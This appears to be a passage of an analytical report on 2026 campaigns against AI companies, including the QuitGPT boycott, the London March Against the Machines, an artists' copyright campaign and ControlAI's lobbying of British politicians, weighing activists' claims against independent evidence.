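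The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of the campaign, considered this a strength, arguing that consumer boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy. His examples were the 1977 boycott of Nestlé and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light, whose drinkers could order another beer. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a much harder boycott, of generative AI as a whole. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he accused the leading companies of doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. That boycott has worse prospects by Bregman's test, because people who find AI useful have nothing to switch to.

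### How many people quit

Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported a claim of more than 1.5 million QuitGPT participants on 2 March. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a figure of 2.5 million, which counted people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to give up the app or simply posted about the boycott. By June the campaign claimed four million on its website, a number it said came from website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

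Because the total adds these together, it is almost useless as a measure of lost customers. Someone could sign the petition and share two posts while keeping ChatGPT, and the campaign does not explain how it avoids counting that person three times. The introduction to the Psst.org interview says that QuitGPT mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, but in the interview the organisers estimate just over 200,000 cancellations.

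The best independent data comes from the app analytics company Sensor Tower, in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). It shows the anger was real but smaller than the organisers suggest.

| QuitGPT's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Four and a half million people joined | The campaign's totals include people who only shared a post |
| Uninstalls rose by almost 600% after the deal | US uninstalls rose 295% in a day, and over four days averaged three times the previous month's level |
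| The campaign caused over 200,000 cancellations | No independent count; this would be about 0.4% of individual subscribers |
| The cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion | OpenAI's shares were not on a stock exchange, so they had no daily market price |

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US app store rose by 775% on 28 February. American downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. But most users kept using the app. Daily use in the United States was only 2% lower than in the previous week, and worldwide daily use rose by 3% on Monday. Few people normally delete an app, so even a small rise in deletions can look dramatic as a percentage.

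Claude benefited at once. It rose from 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January to first place a month later, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its downloads had already jumped by 37% on 27 February, when people learned that Anthropic would not sign, so admiration for Anthropic explains some of the rise. Lee could not track individuals between the two apps, but the timing makes it very likely that many people switched. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

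The effect faded over the spring. *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026) cites later Sensor Tower figures showing that ChatGPT's uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Some of that increase reflects ChatGPT's growth, since more users normally means more uninstalls. Its monthly users were up 78% in April, so uninstalls per user were only about 30% higher than a year before.

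### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI first defended the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 February. The company said the contract had stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's, and that it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The AI would run only on OpenAI's cloud servers, not on the weapons, and OpenAI staff would help oversee it. But the contract allowed the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is a broad permission if the law itself allows too much.

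On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition to its deal in which the department agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

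This is the most substantial concession in any of these cases, and it came within three days of the surge in uninstalls, but it has limits. The new text covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so whether it covers data collected by accident is open to dispute. OpenAI announced no change to the terms on weapons, which prohibit the AI from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also did not promise to end its executives' political donations, which had started the campaign.

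QuitGPT deserves some of the credit, but probably not all. OpenAI said it had changed the wording to make its principles as clear as possible. The organisers themselves mention pressure from OpenAI's employees, and the company may have feared losing them more than losing a small share of its subscribers. Customers, employees and journalists were complaining at the same time, and nothing OpenAI has published shows whose complaints mattered most.

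The boycott did not threaten OpenAI's income. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, calculated that if ten million users left, 5% of whom had been paying about $20 a month, the company would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is around 0.4% of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn. QuitGPT estimated 200,000 cancellations, which would cost the company $4 million a month at the same price. By comparison, Sora was reportedly costing OpenAI about $30 million a month.

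Competition looks like a bigger threat to ChatGPT than the boycott. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the boycott took off. ChatGPT still gained users because the market was growing so fast. It had about 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from the Chinese technology site DoNews, which cites Bloomberg. Paying users, including individuals and businesses, rose from about 59 million to over 100 million. The boycott may have slowed ChatGPT's growth, but it did not reduce its number of users.

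QuitGPT shows how quickly an online post can lead to offline activity. Its organisers held a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures against a contract worth more than $1 million a year, high-school students in Minnesota handed out flyers at a protest, and students at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave. Connective action developed into organisation, much as the seed claim would predict, but the anger was not about slop. Reddit's anti-AI forums also seem not to have been QuitGPT's main source of support, since the posts about action that Zhang and colleagues found there rarely named it.

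### Can shame stop the AI companies?

The American technologist and blogger Anil Dash thinks critics of AI have been wrong to rely on shame. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, Dash (2026) accepts that shame has worked within creative communities, where people who use AI can expect contempt. But AI companies earn as much from an embarrassed user as from a proud one, and Dash argues that Silicon Valley has already accounted for shame in its business plans.

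Dash's evidence comes from earlier technologies. Activists spent years trying to make people ashamed of using Facebook, and some users still sound sheepish when they admit to being on it, but they haven't left. The #DeleteUber campaign early in Trump's first term briefly frightened Uber's leaders, but they adapted, and most people forgot what the anger was about. Dash thinks shaming AI users similarly makes people talk less about using AI but doesn't stop them from using it.

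The rise in ChatGPT's users fits this argument, although it doesn't prove it. Dash doesn't measure how many people shame has discouraged, and that number is hard to find because people who never opened an account don't appear in a company's statistics. Experiments better support the idea that shame makes people quieter about using AI. Raj and colleagues found that readers rate creative writing lower when they believe AI was involved, so writers who use AI have a reason to hide it. This is a problem for the platforms' labels, many of which rely on creators to declare their use of AI, because creators will be less willing to label their work honestly as contempt for AI content grows.

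McDonald's and Hachette both retreated after public shaming, but they are weak counterexamples to Dash because they used AI rather than sold it, and their products could easily do without it. The AI companies lost almost nothing when one advertisement disappeared. LinkedIn is a better counterexample. It belongs to Microsoft, one of the largest investors in AI, and it agreed to drop an AI feature while trying to deal with complaints about slop. The concession was still small for a company that sells AI in many other products.

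Dash proposes that critics offer people something better instead. The model is a video Zohran Mamdani made before becoming mayor of New York, filmed in a part of the Bronx that had swung towards Trump. Mamdani asked voters what they cared about, listened without arguing, and then asked whether cheaper rent, buses and childcare would improve their lives. Dash wants critics to treat AI users the same way, by pointing them to tools that respect privacy and the environment and belong to the people who use them. Dash thinks critics prefer mockery partly because it is easier and wins praise from their friends.

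QuitGPT's success in its first weeks supports this advice. The organisers could suggest a different chatbot, so they did not need to convince people that using one was disgraceful. But the alternative that gained most was Claude, a product of another large AI company rather than the kind of community-owned tool Dash has in mind. Such a boycott can reward one AI company for behaving better than another without reducing the industry's power.

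Dash also expects too much from the offer. Dash doesn't think anyone who makes slop would refuse if critics offered them tools for making "something amazing" and a community of creators. That may be true of someone who makes silly pictures for fun, but Harry Chang, the TikTok supplement seller, would probably want to know how much it pays.

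## Pull the Plug and the London march

IBTimes UK treats Pull the Plug as a clear example of online anger becoming organised, so the group's origins are a good test of that claim. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. They meant it to be a popular movement from the start, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

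Lurken had helped to start one of Britain's best-known protest movements before Pull the Plug, although the group's website calls its founders "a small group of ordinary people", which may be how they see themselves. The site's *About Us* page lists a team of five, including a content lead, a tech lead and a fundraiser who seeks money from members, foundations and individual donors. IBTimes UK's description of a campaign without much formal structure is therefore misleading. The page doesn't name the foundations. The tech lead says he built the website "without using AI at all".

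On the same page, the group says it is neither against technology nor "anti-AI". It still belongs to the anti-AI movement in the broad sense, because it organises people to restrict how governments and companies use AI. In early 2026 it conceded on its website that AI was helpful for spell checks and DIY tips, but complained about lost jobs, teenagers confiding in chatbots, and the use of AI by the army, the police and the courts. It came closest to criticising slop when it said that AI makes videos, images and text "for next to no money" by copying artists who were never asked or paid, though that complaint is about harm to artists rather than to viewers.

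### The demand for citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. For each assembly, organisers use a lottery to choose a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence in small groups over several days, and vote on recommendations. Supporters argue that people who have had time to study a question will give better answers than people replying to a poll, and that lobbyists have little influence over members who never stand for election.

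Earlier assemblies have had mixed results. Ireland's best-known assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. Britain held a climate assembly in 2020 at the request of parliamentary committees, and ministers were free to ignore its recommendations.

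None of these assemblies could make law, which is why Pull the Plug insists on the word "binding". But a British assembly could bind the government only if Parliament passed a law to that effect, and a later Parliament could repeal it. Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigns have often asked for assemblies and rarely made much progress.

People had asked for an assembly on AI before Pull the Plug existed. In August 2024, Davies (2024), in *UK Coalition for Public Deliberation on AI*, invited campaigners to a meeting about holding a national one by the following March. A petition for an assembly whose recommendations the government "must enact" closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Most petitions get little publicity, so 85 signatures don't prove that the public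 disliked the idea. But very few of the people who used the phrase "AI slop" online that year, more than two million times in total, can have been asking for an assembly.

Pull the Plug also said it would set up an assembly itself if the government refused. Activists had done something similar in July 2025, when a grassroots network brought 85 people, chosen by lottery from more than 1,000 applicants, to London for three days. House of the People's *The People's Charter* lists their demands, including higher taxes on wealth, a ban on corporate lobbying and a cap on rents. Such an assembly can publish demands but cannot bind anyone. Critics may also suspect that a movement that sets the programme will get the answers it wants.

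### From OpenAI to a church hall

Pull the Plug's first big event was the March Against the Machines, held in London on Saturday 28 February 2026. Its main partner was PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Another organiser was Mad Youth Organise, which wants to tax large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, ran the discussion afterwards.

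The marchers met at OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, near King's Cross, and walked to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping for speeches at each. A cyclist playing Daft Punk rode at the back. Lloyd Evans, a hostile columnist who was evidently at the same march, complains in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) that it held up a number 73 bus and, for a few minutes, an ambulance.

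The speakers raised different concerns. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation and had worked in the AI industry for twelve years, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, talked about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about electricity. According to the independent news site Real Media, he said developers of about 140 planned data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts, more than the whole country's peak use that February. Developers don't build everything they request, so the comparison reflects their ambitions better than the likely demand. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons.

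The two main organisers made different demands. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, while PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause "in principle". On its sign-up page, PauseAI explained that each company would agree to stop if every other company and country stopped too, with independent auditors checking. It counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as already in favour. One marcher recalled his words as "I think so" and wanted a firmer answer.

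That marcher's blog post, *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), has the best description of what happened next. People sat at about a dozen tables in a church hall in Bloomsbury and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Each table chose someone to report back, and somebody then summarised the reports. At the writer's table, three people were worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. In the summary, extinction came first in a long list.

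Everyone there had chosen to come to a protest about AI, so, as a commenter under the post pointed out, this was not a citizens' assembly in the usual sense. Another commenter replied that such discussions still help people learn, make friends and come back next time. That may have been the more useful result for a new group trying to turn one march into a movement. Real Media reported that dozens of people took part and worked on a strategy for Pull the Plug to promote.

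### How many people marched

The organisers called the London march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. PauseAI put attendance at more than 300 in its press release (2026), while an Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands" in *March Against the Machines* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026).

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The opening rally |
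| Real Media | "Around a couple of hundred" | People who went to the companies' offices |
| Transformer | 300 | The peak |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | The march |
| *thoughts on the pause ai protest* | About 300, probably between 200 and 500 | The march |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | The march |

Most of these figures are compatible. A crowd that starts at 100 can grow to 300 as latecomers arrive, and 500 different people could have come for some part of the day. The exception is "thousands", which was reported by someone who was there as a media volunteer for a group sympathetic to the march. Nobody else gave a figure close to that, including the organisers, who had reason to report a big crowd. The best estimate is about 300 people at the peak.

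The march was small for a London protest but much larger than PauseAI's demonstration the previous summer, which had drawn a few dozen people. This time, though, PauseAI shared the organising with other groups.

### "Stop the slop"

Some marchers used the language of the online backlash. The blogger heard people chanting "Stop the slop! Stop the slop!" but didn't join in, because "slop is not what I'm worried about". One man repeatedly shouted something about humans and "clankers", an insult for robots and chatbots.

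Several people Transformer interviewed also thought that most uses of AI were frivolous, often citing memes, and doubted that such uses justified the drawbacks. A musician called Andy suggested a licensing system that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. This would restrict slop much more than labels or filters do, but someone would have to decide which uses were legitimate.

Three picture-book authors and illustrators attended the march together. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She told Transformer that AI was scraping artists' work, "regurgitating it and replacing us". Her complaint overlapped with the backlash against slop but was mainly about theft and lost work.

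Other subjects were more prominent. Transformer found that the environment was among the most common concerns, and people often mentioned data centres and water. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer heard people talk about nature, jobs and losing control of technology at work and in schools. About half the placards the blogger saw were PauseAI's, with slogans such as "if you can't steer, don't race", and another third were Pull the Plug's. Evans joined in a chant of "It's not too late to regulate" and heard another about everyone dying.

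In the church hall, one table reported that everyone there agreed people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. This is a much smaller demand than preventing human extinction, but it closely resembles what Reddit users wanted when they kept pressing "not interested" on slop, since both groups objected to companies putting AI in front of them without asking.

Marchers also disagreed about which complaints belonged at the march. The blogger feared that AI would kill everyone and thought a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood had drowned out that message. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* made the opposite objection, that the speakers were hyping AI with "doomer" rhetoric about how powerful it would become. Given these opposing objections, the march is better described as a coalition than as one online grievance that had moved onto the street.

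### How the marchers got there

No account of the march includes a survey of how people heard about it, so there is little evidence on recruitment. Most of that evidence suggests that people were recruited through friends and existing organisations.

The blogger, a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director, went with a girlfriend. A commenter met a partner's mother there, who had been involved with Extinction Rebellion for some time and had attended earlier PauseAI protests. The three illustrators came together. The charity Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres the same weekend, also supported the march. In Pull the Plug's sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, the organisers promised free food and urged people to "Bring a placard, bring a friend!"

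*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the organisers, describes how, after a lot of work on flyers and promotion, "virtually everyone" who came turned out to have a personal connection to someone else attending. The writer compares recruiting protesters to getting people to come and see your band at the local bar. This is one organiser's impression of a protest in another country, but the London anecdotes fit it well.

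It isn't clear which group brought more people. PauseAI and Pull the Plug took sign-ups on separate pages, and an early copy of PauseAI's page lists 92 people as going. One commenter guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, based partly on sign-ups on the events site Luma. But Pull the Plug also took sign-ups through a separate form, so the Luma numbers may not be a reliable guide.

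Some marchers clearly came from outside AI policy circles. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about OpenAI's new military contract, since thousands of people were deleting ChatGPT over it that day, but the people he asked hadn't been following the story. They may have heard about the march on social media, or from a friend, a union or a local climate group. Without a survey, it's unclear how many came through each.

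The march also had little to do with the boycott of ChatGPT. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer argued that people "can't shop their way out" of the problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies all had defence deals. QuitGPT gave nearly the opposite advice, telling people to cancel one subscription and take out another.

### The robot and the Grok video

IBTimes UK bases its case for Pull the Plug's online reach largely on two videos, one of the robot with the fake gun and one about the Grok deepfakes, which it describes as associated or connected with the movement. It credits the robot footage to Inside AI, not to Pull the Plug. It describes the Grok video as a mixture of news footage, interviews and investigative reporting but doesn't say who made it. It also doesn't say who paid for either video.

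The Grok video covered a story that was already major news. In the weeks around Pull the Plug's launch, sexualised images made with Grok, some of them of children, led to investigations or bans in several countries. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running list kept by academics, records that Grok eventually limited image-making to paying subscribers, which caused another row. Because the video compiled news reports about the scandal, it may have spread anger that those reports had already caused. Its 2.2 million likes therefore can't all be counted as support for a new British campaign for citizens' assemblies.

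The robot video had more than 300,000 views, and one in a thousand of those viewers would have been enough to make up the whole march. Even a tiny effect on recruitment could therefore have mattered, and the lack of a documented recruit doesn't rule out such an effect. But the viewers could have been anywhere in the world, and IBTimes UK doesn't say whether they saw the video before or after the march, or identify anyone who joined because of either clip. Its description of such videos as "built for intensity rather than action" also somewhat undermines its own argument.

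Pull the Plug makes its own videos. Harry, who handles its media, works on its YouTube channel, and the group has accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky. Records of how people who signed up found the group would be much better evidence than the view counts of other people's clips.

### Did the backlash produce Pull the Plug?

The timing is consistent with the seed claim. When Atkinson and Lurken set up the group, people had been complaining about AI pictures for about three years and using the word "slop" widely for eighteen months. PauseAI fits the claim less clearly. It began after the first complaints about image generators but before the word "slop" reached the wider public, and it focused from the start on the danger of advanced AI.

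The founders' backgrounds count against the claim. Lurken came from the climate movement, and Extinction Rebellion had demanded citizens' assemblies before Pull the Plug did. Atkinson had worked in film, where people had good reason to worry about AI video, so he may have shared some of the anger online. That would give him a motive, but it doesn't show that the backlash led him to campaigning. The group's partners, organising methods and main demand look like those of experienced activists taking up a new subject, much as resource mobilisation theory would predict.

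The demands are also a poor match for the backlash, because Pull the Plug's main request isn't for labels, filters or an end to payments for slop. A citizens' assembly of 100 people might recommend all of these, but it might also decide that slop such as cat soap operas is harmless and focus on the police instead.

The backlash may still have helped Pull the Plug, even if it did not start the group. It supplied a chant, a few insults and perhaps some of the marchers, and it probably made people more willing to listen to a group that criticised AI.

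### What happened after February

The group continued to campaign on several issues. Its members put up posters at OpenAI's London office over the use of AI in warfare. It also started a universities campaign and a London local group, and one of its campaigners looks for ways to help existing campaigns against data centres.

PauseAI grew much faster, and the reasons are better documented. Only two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, credited much of the growth to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone.

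Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's warning. In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Rehman describes putting an astrophysics degree on hold because of a belief that AI could cause human extinction within two years, and crying about it a few times a week. Rehman is only one volunteer, but the timing of the new sign-ups suggests that many others also joined out of fear. Nobody in either account mentions joining PauseAI because of bad AI images.

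On 21 November, about 1,000 people attended what PauseAI called its largest rally yet. Even if all of them had signed up in September, at least 95% of the new supporters did not attend. Many presumably live far from London, but filling in a form is also much easier than spending a Saturday at a rally.

On 5 December, Pull the Plug held its second March Against the Machines, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that hundreds of people followed giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) names Extinction Rebellion as a joint organiser this time. "Hundreds" is too vague to show whether the march had grown since February.

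Preparations for the march relied heavily on existing movements. Pull the Plug's form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs to walk with. It had no bloc for artists or people sick of slop, although they could tick "other". The group's stated grievances included copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage.

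Afterwards the organisers held another people's assembly. According to Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*, it was held to discuss the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". That Citizens' Assembly may be the "AI Sitting" listed on House of the People's website. If so, activists had gone ahead with their own assembly, as Pull the Plug had threatened, but they still needed the government to act on the assembly's decisions.

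## The artists' copyright campaign and ControlAI's work in Parliament

IBTimes UK's other two examples, Stealing Isn't Innovation and ControlAI, had much more organisation behind them than Pull the Plug. The coalition of entertainment industry bodies and unions that launched Stealing Isn't Innovation was nearly three years old at the time. ControlAI had been meeting British politicians for about nineteen months when IBTimes UK published its article.

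### Who launched Stealing Isn't Innovation

The Human Artistry Campaign coalition launched Stealing Isn't Innovation in the United States on 22 January 2026. About 800 people signed its declaration, including the novelists George Saunders and Jodi Picoult, the actors Cate Blanchett and Scarlett Johansson, and the musician Billy Corgan (Sato, 2026, *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*).

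The Human Artistry Campaign launched in March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. More than 40 organisations supported it, according to Aswad in *AI and Copyright*, including the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, and the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the big record labels. The coalition had grown to 180 organisations by the time of the new campaign, according to Hypebot's *Musicians ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign Launches*. The American Federation of Musicians, the musicians' union, is also a member.

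IBTimes UK describes Stealing Isn't Innovation as individual concern that became a coordinated statement. Many signatories surely worried about AI already, but the organisers planned the launch centrally. An advance announcement on script.ie (2026) promised print and digital advertisements, including a full spread in the *New York Times*. On launch day, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told readers that they might notice "a visual traffic jam of static across creators' accounts" on social media and would find the same message in newspapers and at bus stations.

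The organisers came up with the idea for the protest and set its timing, though someone scrolling past the static could easily have thought it was spontaneous. The creators presumably agreed with what they posted, so it wasn't fake. Here an organisation was filling the feeds, which is the opposite of what IBTimes UK describes. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people saw or shared the posts.

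### What the signatories wanted

A company trains a generative AI model by copying huge numbers of texts, pictures or recordings and adjusting the model until it can produce similar material. The signatories objected that companies had done this without asking or paying. They wanted AI companies to get licences from creators and copyright owners first, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). The campaign's best argument that licensing is practical was that several AI companies had already signed deals, as IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) explains.

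The organisers wanted to shame the companies and to stop a change in the law. According to the announcement on script.ie, some members of Congress were considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright.

None of this requires disliking AI content. A musician whose recordings were used to train a song generator without permission has the same complaint whether the generator's songs are good or bad, and good songs may do more damage because they compete better with the musician's own.

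The complaints about copying and about slop both concern competition. Sato's headline refers to "an AI slop future" because the campaign warned that uncontrolled copying could cause a flood of low-quality AI content. The backlash had provided a popular word for an argument the coalition had been making since 2023.

### Artists' protests since 2022

Artists' anger about training spread online before the industry organised. In December 2022, after AI images appeared on the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional artists, users filled the page with copies of a picture that crossed out the letters "AI". This was connective action in Bennett and Segerberg's sense, since anyone could join by uploading one picture. The protest came three months before the Human Artistry Campaign and more than a year before "slop" was widely used for AI images.

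Lawsuits soon followed. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Ortiz and many of the ArtStation protesters did the same kind of work, so the lawsuit and the online protest probably drew on some of the same networks.

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 relied on much older organisations. The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from July to November. Both unions were fighting over pay from streaming as well as AI. The writers won a rule that studios could not make them use AI, and the actors won requirements for consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of a performer. The writers' contract left open whether studios could train AI on their scripts.

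In December 2024, the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, campaigned against the proposal. The organisers of Stealing Isn't Innovation credited the musicians with helping to defeat it and asked Americans to do the same.

Five children's book illustrators, including Chris Haughton and Benji Davies, started We Are Better Than This, a 2026 campaign with a video voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes. They accuse the government of protecting large technology companies and ask people to sign a petition to make AI companies disclose their training data. They also ask for donations to pay for printing, a website and administration. The illustrators had to look for money and helpers, whereas the Human Artistry Campaign could rely on the members and staff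 of established industry bodies.

### The copyright dispute in late 2026

American courts have not settled whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. The companies rely on "fair use", a legal rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, how much the new use differs from the original and whether it damages the original's market.

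Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies over training on books in June 2025, but their reasoning conflicted. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm, but said that such training would be illegal in many cases.

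Of the legal reasoning so far, Chhabria's is the closest to the complaint about slop. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. Alsup rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing books. If other courts follow Chhabria, the quantity of AI content could help artists win. Its quality would matter only indirectly, since buyers are less likely to choose an unreadable book over a good one.

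English law is no clearer. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

Licences have caused a dispute among the campaign's own members. The American Federation of Musicians says on *Human Made Human Paid*, the website of its new campaign in autumn 2026, that it has sued Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. It accuses them of licensing recordings to the song generators Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents these labels, helped start the coalition that the union belongs to.

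The record companies and the musicians had agreed that AI companies should pay, but that left open who would get the money. Artists' groups in several countries raised a related problem in June, when they demanded that labels get musicians' consent before including them in AI deals (Houghton, 2026, *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*). A famous singer may be able to refuse, but a session musician who played on an old record has much less power to do so.

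### Did the backlash produce the artists' campaign?

Artists had protested online before the Human Artistry Campaign began, so those protests could have led to it. But trade bodies and unions set up the coalition, and no account of its founding traces it to ArtStation or any other online protest. These organisations had members they could recruit, lawyers and a financial interest in licences, which broadly fits resource mobilisation theory. The Authors Guild thanked members such as Jonathan Franzen and Scott Turow for signing, which suggests that some signatures came through existing memberships.

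The demands overlap with only part of the online backlash. Artists in forums such as r/ArtistHate also objected to unlicensed training, so the campaign represents their complaint fairly well. It does little for people who want slop out of their feeds, and licensing could even make their feeds worse by giving song generators a secure legal supply of training data.

Other copyright campaigns also supply content for people to share. Not AI's to Take, an Australian petition with 13,530 signatures, offers supporters a toolkit, a form letter to their member of parliament and updates on "ways to share it with others". When several of a user's friends post its slogan, they are expressing their own opinions but also sharing a design that the organisers prepared.

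### How ControlAI recruits politicians

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit, in 2023. It wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities, because it believes such a system could cause human extinction. Since November 2024 it has systematically briefed British politicians on this risk and asked them to sign a public statement.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on an effective altruism forum, has the best description of the results. According to the post, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. ControlAI had approached most of them without an introduction. The analysis relies partly on figures from ControlAI's staff, and it was written for a friendly audience. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of them worry about extinction from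 AI.

Politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, but the success rate is still high. It also explains how a small organisation could build support without a large public following.

Messages from the public played a much smaller part. ControlAI had a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, which by the post's estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and at most 8% of all signatures. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that it has its supporters "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". This is true in a limited sense, but ControlAI is also trying to persuade visitors to send more. The emails may also have made some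 politicians more willing to accept a meeting, an effect the estimate doesn't include.

It isn't clear how the subscribers found ControlAI. Some may have come from viral videos, but it isn't clear whether ControlAI paid anyone to make them. Its website links to an April 2026 *Washington Post* article about "AI doom influencers" as press coverage, but the link doesn't show that ControlAI paid any influencers. The evidence that organisations put content into people's feeds is much stronger for the artists' campaign.

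### How many politicians signed

ControlAI has publicised its running total since at least November 2025. The early figures below come from its social media (ControlAI, 2025), and the later ones come from California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the effective altruists' post and Fortune (2026).

| Date | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | 85 | ControlAI |
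| 11 November 2025 | 90 | ControlAI |
| Week of 11 December 2025 | More than 100 | California Insider |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* |
| June 2026 | "More than 100" | IBTimes UK |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Fortune |

The figure in the June article was therefore correct but six months old. About four in five of the politicians who had signed by May did so before the end of 2025, so the first March Against the Machines and the boycott of ChatGPT, which came later, cannot explain their support.

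"Parliamentarians" also covers more than MPs. Of the 125 supporters in May, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. About 46 of the 650 MPs in the Commons had signed, or 7%, which is impressive for a small lobbying group but far from a majority.

### What a signature means

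ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commits a politician to very little. It warns that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour member who signs is asking the government to do what the party has already said it would do.

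The statement could cover anything from compulsory safety tests to strict limits on training. It doesn't ask for a ban, and signatories don't promise to vote for a particular bill. This probably helps explain why politicians from so many parties have signed it. ControlAI also puts supporters' names and faces on its website, which gives them some reason to act consistently with the statement later.

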